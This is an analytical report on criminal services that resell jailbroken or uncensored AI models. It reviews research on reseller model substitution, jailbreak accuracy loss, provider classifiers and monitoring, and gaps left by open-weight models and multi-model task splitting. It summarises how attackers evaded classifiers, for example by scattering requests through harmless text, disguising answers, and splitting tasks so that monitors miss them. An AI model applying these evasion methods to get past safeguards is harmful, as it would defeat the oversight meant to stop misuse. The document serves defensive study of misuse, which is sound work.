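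Zhang and colleagues examined three of the services in depth, testing eight models on each. They identified the models by sending standard questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. This method was right 96% of the time on servers whose models they already knew. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers looked more like those of a different model than the promised one. In another three, the answers matched the promised model unusually poorly.

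Some of the mismatches suggest that customers were getting less than they paid for. On two services, requests for GPT-5 got answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that costs far less to run. In four of the 11 cases, though, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply.

Buyers can get poor answers even when a reseller supplies the right model. The largest loss of accuracy involved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had passed the identity check. It answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. Changed settings or a shared supplier might explain why all three did so badly.

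Jailbreaks also worked differently through the resellers than through the official APIs. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to one jailbreak scored 0.90 through Google's API and less than 0.70 through all three resellers. With GPT-5 mini and a different jailbreak, the score through one reseller was double the official score, although both were very low. An operator who buys access from a reseller therefore cannot assume that a jailbreak will work as well as it does on the official API.

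In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they asked 25 questions five times each, choosing questions that the model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. Seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices gave noticeably different results from the official API, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the results suggest a link with price but don't establish one. At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official API.

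The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Six relays still differed from the official API, but the verdict changed for seven of the 35 relay-model combinations they retested. A single check can therefore go out of date within weeks. Passing is also weak evidence that a relay serves only the model it advertises. In a simulation where a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers came from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

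Five relays also counted 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Three of them counted more than 4,400 tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added hidden instructions or miscounted. They confirmed from the account balance at one relay that customers paid for the extra tokens, so a low price per token can still lead to a high bill.

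Four relays also returned tool calls, which are instructions for the customer's software to take an action, even though the requests had prohibited tool calls. The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary questions about coding and software setup.

Both studies cover general resellers, whose customers include programmers and researchers as well as criminals. Neither sample was random, and Wu and colleagues excluded relays that accepted only cryptocurrency or had no English interface. The studies' failure rates therefore cannot be applied directly to bypass services. But many bypass services may depend on similar relays for cheap access, and their customers are less able to notice a substitution. A researcher can send the same question to the official API and compare the answers, but the official API would probably refuse a request for malware.

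### The jailbreak tax

Even with the right model, a jailbreak can make the answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy. It is hard to judge whether instructions for a bomb are correct, and researchers usually have no unrestricted version of the model for comparison, so the study used maths and biology questions with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse these questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to overcome the refusals, and compared the answers with those of the original models.

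They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses, counting only the questions it answers:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model is normally right 80% of the time but only 60% of the time under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

Jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92% of its normal level. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. Under the worst jailbreak in one test, it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, losing 91% of its normal accuracy. Jailbreaks that heavily reworded the question tended to reduce accuracy the most.

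Nikolić and colleagues found no clear connection between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. A seller's claimed success rate can therefore mislead buyers. Suppose a model is normally right 90% of the time. A jailbreak that gets an answer to 90% of requests but cuts accuracy from 90% to 18% produces a correct answer to 16% of requests. One that gets an answer to only 40% of requests but cuts accuracy from 90% to 85.5% produces a correct answer to 34% of requests, about twice as many.

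The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training by rewriting harmless maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs. Some jailbreaks got answers almost every time, but they reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with biology questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

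Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the difference. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguised the text of the question, and weaker models often failed to decipher it.

The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task instead of answering questions, the average loss was 40%. A bypass service may therefore be better at supplying facts than at running a long attack.

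Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models, used harmless questions, and included many jailbreaks that Anthropic's current classifiers would block. They still advise AI companies not to count on jailbreaks making strong models less capable.

### How much the services help offenders

Sellers' figures don't reliably show what buyers achieve. Kriminal's count of messages and users, even if accurate, would not show whether anyone used the answers to commit a crime. Lin and colleagues studied 14 services. Sellers advertised six of them as able to do anything, but the demonstrations in the advertisements covered only code and phishing.

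Independent studies have found much less benefit. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users reported saving time with AI, but mainly on general programming and mainly if they could already program. Ordinary chatbots can do most of that work without a jailbreak. Beginners usually did better with ready-made attack scripts, and they valued the company of other hackers as much as the technical knowledge. When Claude became popular on the forums in 2026, people again used it mostly for general code, and many newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful from it.

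AI had a greater effect on spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already highly automated and earned little from each attempt. Most people running these schemes used mainstream AI products rather than ones built for crime.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined posts about fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found little discussion of AI. About three in every thousand posts and comments mentioned AI, and names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT appeared 109 times. The paper describes this as a measurable presence, but counts of forum posts do not measure use.

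Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much models help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that the models gave limited useful help over several turns of conversation when the researchers used no advanced jailbreaks. That result roughly describes what an offender gets without a bypass service, but not how much more a good jailbreak would provide.

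Lin and colleagues also looked for evidence that criminals had used the services' output. They found none of the services' malicious code in the records of VirusTotal, which scans files for malware, and no real phishing email or website that closely matched the ones the services produced. But a model usually writes something different each time, so this method would miss most real use.

Their phishing test measured quality more directly by showing 83 people a mixture of real phishing emails, genuine emails and emails from the malicious services. Participants recognised 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the ordinary phishing emails. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were unusually suspicious, also marking 93 of 250 genuine emails as phishing, and they could not see sender addresses or web addresses. Even so, the services' phishing was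 less convincing than what criminals were already producing without AI.

Less convincing phishing emails can still be profitable if they cost little to produce. Participants were unsure about roughly 15% of the emails and accepted about 7% of the services' emails as genuine, compared with 16% of the ordinary phishing emails. A criminal could fool the same number of people by sending a little over twice as many of the services' emails. These emails may also be an improvement for someone who writes poor English or has no phishing email to copy.

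Code that often fails can also be worth buying if it is cheap enough that the buyer can discard many failures. DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages, and 63% of its answers to coding requests passed every check, so each passing program cost about 2.5 cents. A conventional computer worm was on sale for $399 at the time, though a short program is far from a finished attack.

How much a service helps also depends on what its buyer could get elsewhere. A beginner who can download a tested script for free gains little from a chatbot that writes a worse one. A bypass service helps more when no ready-made script fits the target or when the buyer cannot find a working jailbreak.

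Buyers also need to be able to recognise a bad answer. Anyone can see that a program will not start or that an email reads badly, and can ask again. But in a long attack on a company's network, a beginner may not know which step was wrong. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied gave the same warning about code, saying that people who don't understand it cannot tell which part broke or explain the problem to the model.

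## What a provider can detect and block on its own API

A provider can check who opens an account, what each request and answer contains, and how the account behaves over time. Each check misses some bypass services and inconveniences some honest customers, so the provider has to decide how much inconvenience each check is worth.

### Identity checks at sign-up

Asking new customers for an identity document or a company registration makes it riskier to open an account for a bypass service and more expensive to replace one. If the check raised the price of a usable account from $5 to $50, an operator who loses an account every 500 messages would pay ten cents a message for accounts alone, which is about the most Kriminal charges its customers for a message.

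The check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed it. It also covers only the account holder, so a relay operator with genuine documents could pass without identifying any customers.

Without identity checks, though, a provider cannot block users based on who they are. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after the government lifted the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality.

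Such controls would reduce honest users' privacy and exclude people who lack the right documents. Some of them would probably turn to relays. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, lists verified identity as a possible response to a dangerous jailbreak, between correcting the safeguards and closing the model to the public.

### How Anthropic trains classifiers from written rules

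Once a provider has accepted an account, its classifiers check what the account sends and receives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed tests of Anthropic's classifiers of the same name, which were designed to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a subject, and a bypass service needs something close to one because its operator attaches the same hidden instructions to every customer's request.

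Training the classifiers starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers also include harmless text from contractors, which helps the classifiers recognise ordinary use.

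Anthropic can change a classifier by editing its rules. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

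The original system had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After each token the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the model if the estimate rose too high.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unrestricted model's answer. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none succeeded on all ten questions. One initially appeared to succeed, but the researchers then found a bug that let users receive up to 128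 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers to block chemical-weapons information and tested them with software instead of human attackers. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Customers could tolerate these figures, but the thousands of hours of human attacks had tested only the prototype.

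### The 2026 successor

Human attackers later got through a first-generation system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of the attacks worked on all eight. Some attackers scattered the parts of a request through harmless text, and others got the model to disguise its answer. The output classifier could miss a disguised answer because it did not see the question.

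The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more computation than the two older classifiers.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues run a simple check before a more demanding one. In their final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model calculates internally as it writes. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. Normally, only the company that hosts a model can add a probe, because API customers do not see those internal numbers.

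If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks it, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag only triggers this second check. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two similar classifiers.

The table compares four versions. It gives computing cost relative to the first-generation classifiers.

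| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

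The cost saving is clearer than the security gain. If the final system were as weak as the first and attackers found weaknesses at random, there would still be about a 12% chance that they would find no more than one in that many attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that lacked a probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

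How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

### Classifiers for hacking requests

Few honest customers need detailed help with chemical weapons, so a provider can block the subject without affecting many of them. Bypass services mostly advertise malware and phishing, and computer security requests are harder to block because attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. Help that is useful to both sides is called "dual use". Anthropic sorts computer security requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

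| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, phishing that delivers malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

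Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", so a request must look clearly safe to get through. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker Claude model, which it considers far better for the user than refusing them. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure is much higher than the 0.05% in the classifier study, but a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects.

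When a provider blocks a wider margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, a jailbreak can get further past the block without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says this happened with the jailbreak that led to the government's order. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one, but weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

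These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic uses other classifiers to block some requests for help with these, but a phishing email that only asks for a password may get less scrutiny than one that carries a virus.

OpenAI has also strengthened its models' trained refusals. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks it has already found, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This should help against the old prompts that sellers recycle, but an attacker who can keep trying may still find a prompt that works.

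### How much expert effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

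In April 2026, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Fable 5 took longer to jailbreak on tasks with several steps than on single questions. Xander Davies, the institute's lead tester, wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that within a few hours the team had a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks with several steps.

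These times do not form a simple trend, because the tests covered different subjects and the attackers' methods also improved. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS argues that this made jailbreaks easier to find again, after several years of improving defences.

Protection also varies by subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Much of what bypass services sell is in the second group. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The institute attributes good protection mainly to the effort a company puts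 into it.

The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a better measure of protection against a lone beginner than against a bypass service, because a service's operator has to find a jailbreak only once for all its customers. Seven hours of work spread over 200 customers, roughly the number the first WormGPT had, is about two minutes per customer. If the provider notices the jailbreak and blocks it, the operator has to repeat that work.

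Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider" and expected someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had a reason to say so, since it was arguing that one narrow jailbreak should not take a model off the market, but the institute's results independently support the claim.

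Companies and attackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what they said was evidence of a Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a bypass of the model's safety systems. A company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on how the company defines a jailbreak.

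Anthropic tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to develop, and monitors for successful ones so that it can shut them down before anyone uses them on a large scale. This requires finding a few serious cases in an enormous amount of ordinary traffic.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

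When harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If the provider blocked every flagged request, it would block more than 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

A second check, run only on flagged requests, can clear most of those flagged by mistake. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it clears the other 99% of the harmless requests.

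| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged once | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Flagged twice | about 903 | about 500 | 64% |

The provider misses about 48 more harmful requests but avoids blocking some 49,500 harmless ones. It also runs the second check on only 0.5% of its traffic, so it can use a slower and better one. The benefit will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, so it matters that Anthropic's probe and classifier often disagree.

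Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, the classifier would check 550,000 of every 10 million requests, and the system would refuse 5,000. If 1,000 of the 10 million were harmful, at least four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

Account history can help much more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and that ten accounts send only harmful requests while the rest send none. With the original filter, each of the ten has about 95 flagged requests, while an honest account averages 0.5. A provider that reviews only accounts with at least ten flags would find all ten and almost certainly no honest customers.

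In practice, false alarms are spread less evenly. A security company may set off the filter every day because its normal work resembles an attack. If half the false alarms in this example came from 500 such accounts, each would have about 50 flagged requests. The provider would then have 510 accounts to review, and again fewer than 2% would be harmful. But reviewers could read each account's whole history instead of a single request, which should make it easier to tell a security company from a criminal service.

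### Reviewing conversations and linking accounts

Reviewing whole conversations can reveal an attack split into harmless-looking steps, or a long series of failed jailbreaks. ITPro reports that OpenAI combines automatic detection with human-led review. OpenAI has also expanded the context that its monitoring systems examine for accounts it considers higher risk. But review may come after the model has answered, and a relay's accounts can mix several customers' work.

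The provider also has to keep conversations long enough to examine them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It says the data help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false alarms.

Business customers have reason to object, because their requests may contain trade secrets or patient records. The research company Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". Anthropic says it will not use the data for training or for anything unrelated to safety, will log all human access, and will delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. It acknowledges that the policy has real downsides with customers. These promises would not necessarily stop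 a court from demanding the data. OpenAI tries to avoid part of this problem through automated review of content that its staff cannot read.

To counter account pooling, the provider has to look for what the accounts share, such as payment details, network addresses or repeated text. xAI, for example, could search all its customers' requests for Kriminal's standard instructions, and matches would link the accounts even if each one had sent very little. Stolen keys are harder to link because their owners are unrelated, so the provider may have only the requests as evidence.

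Honest customers' accounts can also appear linked, because employees of one company may use the same network and developers copy system prompts from public templates. Banning every account linked to a suspicious one could punish people who have nothing to do with the operator, so a link is a better reason to review an account than to ban it automatically.

It is difficult to judge how well linking accounts works. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers unpublished to protect the system, and a provider has the same reason to keep quiet about how it links accounts. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences of all kinds on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

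### Revoking keys and banning accounts

If a key is stolen, the provider can revoke it and leave the account open. No one can then use that key, and the owner's products that rely on it stop working until the owner creates a new one. Revoking the key does not remove an intruder who can create new keys.

Banning an account makes sense when the operator opened it, because no innocent owner is harmed. A ban ends a service that depends on one account but only inconveniences an operator who has many. A mistaken ban can be very expensive for an honest business that has built its product on the model.

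Providers also have milder measures for doubtful cases. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of dual-use help to users flagged as potentially high risk. An honest customer flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps the account. Anthropic similarly sends blocked requests to a weaker model, although that model may be good enough for a criminal. At launch, Fable 5's blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Trim had chosen for AI Pentest Checker. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the operator would still need a jailbreak that works on it.

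### Fewer restrictions for verified professionals

Security companies and biology laboratories set off many false alarms, so providers have begun to verify some of them and relax the filters for those accounts. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic first offered it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It also planned to give selected biology researchers a version that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Its later Life Sciences Verification Program covers several Claude models.

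OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to vetted cyber defence organisations, infrastructure maintainers and security researchers, according to Mathrubhumi. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to add defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

These programmes reduce the base-rate problem by removing known professionals from the pool of suspicious accounts. In the earlier example, if the provider could verify all 500 security accounts, it would have only the ten harmful accounts left to review.

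The main objection to these restrictions is that they exclude legitimate users whom the provider has not approved. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and similar work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. A large security company may get approval quickly, but a student or freelance tester may not. Nationality can also matter. When Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 in June 2026, a set of US organisations regained access first, while the company was still negotiating wider access for its American and international partners.

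Anthropic has responded to complaints about over-blocking by saying that broad filters let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier, and that it would narrow them later. Its biology update partly supports this, since everyday health questions now trigger the filters far less often. But in August the company still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and said it would keep adjusting them.

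Verification also gives thieves a new target, the verified accounts themselves. A key stolen from an approved security company could give a bypass service access to a model with fewer safeguards, through an account that reviewers expect to send suspicious requests. The provider therefore has to keep checking whether a verified account's requests still look like that customer's work.

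## Why filtering one provider's API leaves gaps

A provider that blocks every prohibited request on its own API still controls only its own models. Someone it refuses can ask another company's model, run a downloaded one, or split the job into harmless-looking parts and send them to different providers. How much harm the filter prevents depends on how well those alternatives do what the person wants.

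### Asking another model

Suppose three providers block 95%, 90% and 60% of prohibited requests, and their mistakes are independent. All three refuse 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 of the requests, or about 51%. The other 49% get an answer from at least one provider, even though the strictest one answers only 5%.

Real filters' mistakes probably overlap, since the same harmless-looking request may get past several of them. Even so, between 40% and 55% of requests get an answer from at least one provider. The total is 40% if every request that gets past a stricter filter also gets past the weaker ones, because the weakest provider alone answers that many. It is 55% (5% + 10% + 40%) if no request gets past more than one filter.

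The weakest filter therefore matters most, as the table shows. It assumes independent mistakes.

| Block rates | All refuse | Answered somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 60% | 51% | 49% |
| Strictest improves: 99%, 90%, 60% | 53% | 47% |
| Weakest improves: 95%, 90%, 90% | 77% | 23% |
| A fourth model never refuses | 0% | 100% |

The strictest provider could eliminate four-fifths of its own mistakes and reduce the total by only about two percentage points.

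A provider's own older models can also be the weak point. OpenAI measured refusal rates on cyber jailbreak requests of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, a customer able to use both models would get an answer to at least 41% of the requests, or 46% if the models' failures to refuse were independent. OpenAI's other safeguards might stop some of these answers, and OpenAI could at least see the requests to both models.

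*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports large differences between models in its fraud tests. AISI graded answers from 14 models on a scale from 1, a refusal, to 6, a tool that could carry out the task with almost no human direction. A grade of 3 meant a draft that still needed work, and 4 meant material ready to use. When the requests sounded legitimate, the estimated average grade ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a small uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

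Changing the model affected the grades far more than adding a simple jailbreak to the system prompt, which made almost no difference. AISI expects more sophisticated jailbreaks to work better, but someone who has only a simple one may find it easier to get help by switching models.

Switching still takes some effort, because the user has to know which model to try and then get access to it. A bypass service can do both for its customers. Kriminal's code listed several companies' models, and Trim told forum readers which models to try when Claude refused.

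### Models that no provider supervises

Open-weight models make substitution easier still. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot apply these measures to every copy or withdraw the model. Trained refusals remain, but users can often remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

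*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the study that found 32 forum listings involving uncensored models, also tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. By June 2024 the site hosted more than 700,000 language models. Installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would have taken more than 13 years, so the researchers needed another way to identify the uncensored ones.

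The researchers first collected 17,104 candidate models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They then mapped how the models were related by recording which model each developer had started from and which data they had used for further training. A model trained on data without refusals is probably uncensored, even if its description doesn't say so. The researchers labelled 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safety training and 171 datasets, then trained software to classify the rest using these labels and relationships.

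The software classified 11,598 models as uncensored. To check the results, the researchers tested 84 of these models and 22 ordinary ones with 55 harmful requests each, and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. The uncensored models responded without a recognised refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary models. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%.

These response rates do not show that the answers worked. FreedomGPT's uncensored model also answered most coding requests, but most of its code did not compile.

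The count also includes models that were never meant for crime. The most popular, an early Mistral AI model with nearly 20 million downloads, had no built-in moderation. Developers can build legitimate products on such a model, so its downloads do not measure criminal use. GPT-J 6B, which powered the first WormGPT, had almost 6 million downloads.

The researchers also found 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Many offered uncensored chat or erotic role play, and some offered help with hacking or malicious code. One web application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

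These models would stay available even if Hugging Face removed them. The study found that a third of them had spread to five other hosting platforms, and people can keep private copies. New uncensored models also rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

Some users of open-weight models are still supervised, however. The strongest models need expensive hardware, so some users rent access from a company that hosts them. That company can filter requests and close accounts, as the gateway that supplied Llama 3.3 to Kriminal could have done. Models that run on a consumer graphics card are easier to use privately, but they are weaker. As of August 2025, they trailed the best models by a year or less, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

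### What one provider can see

A provider sees only the requests that reach its own systems. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. It had high confidence that they had used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. If they used another company's model, even perfect monitoring of Gemini could not have revealed that use.

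Users can also divide one project among several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that someone can give the difficult but harmless parts to a strong model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that does not refuse them.

One experiment measured how often AI models could be used to produce programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model did not produce this increase, so it came from combining the models. However, the tasks were artificial, GPT-4 judged the results, and some other pairs of models gained much less.

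This is harder to prevent than jailbreaking. A better jailbreak detector would not help, because the strong model never produces anything it should have refused. To stop it by filtering individual requests, Anthropic would have to refuse ordinary programming work.

More recent experiments suggest that this still works with stronger models. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model directed copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. The open-weight model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises on its own but 37% to 40% with their help. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

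Brown and colleagues describe a campaign against 30 targets in which attackers split their work into small tasks that looked defensive and gave them to Claude. Anthropic later discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

Researchers are now trying to make those connections automatically. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues for detectors that analyze many conversations together, and *Magnet* (2026) uses 336 scenarios to test three ways of checking one user's sessions.

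Brown and colleagues also compare requests across users' accounts. Their system gives each request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the strongest evidence together and decides whether it is part of an attack. Most requests never reach this step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

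The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and compared this system with a standard monitor.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped in both tests, but the system caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, it would block about 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations, so its alerts are better suited to choosing accounts for review than to blocking automatically.

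Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, using 1,159 user IDs. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused similar ones across accounts. This is promising for detecting bypass services, which also reuse jailbreaks. But a determined attacker could still disguise related tasks, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not solve the problem.

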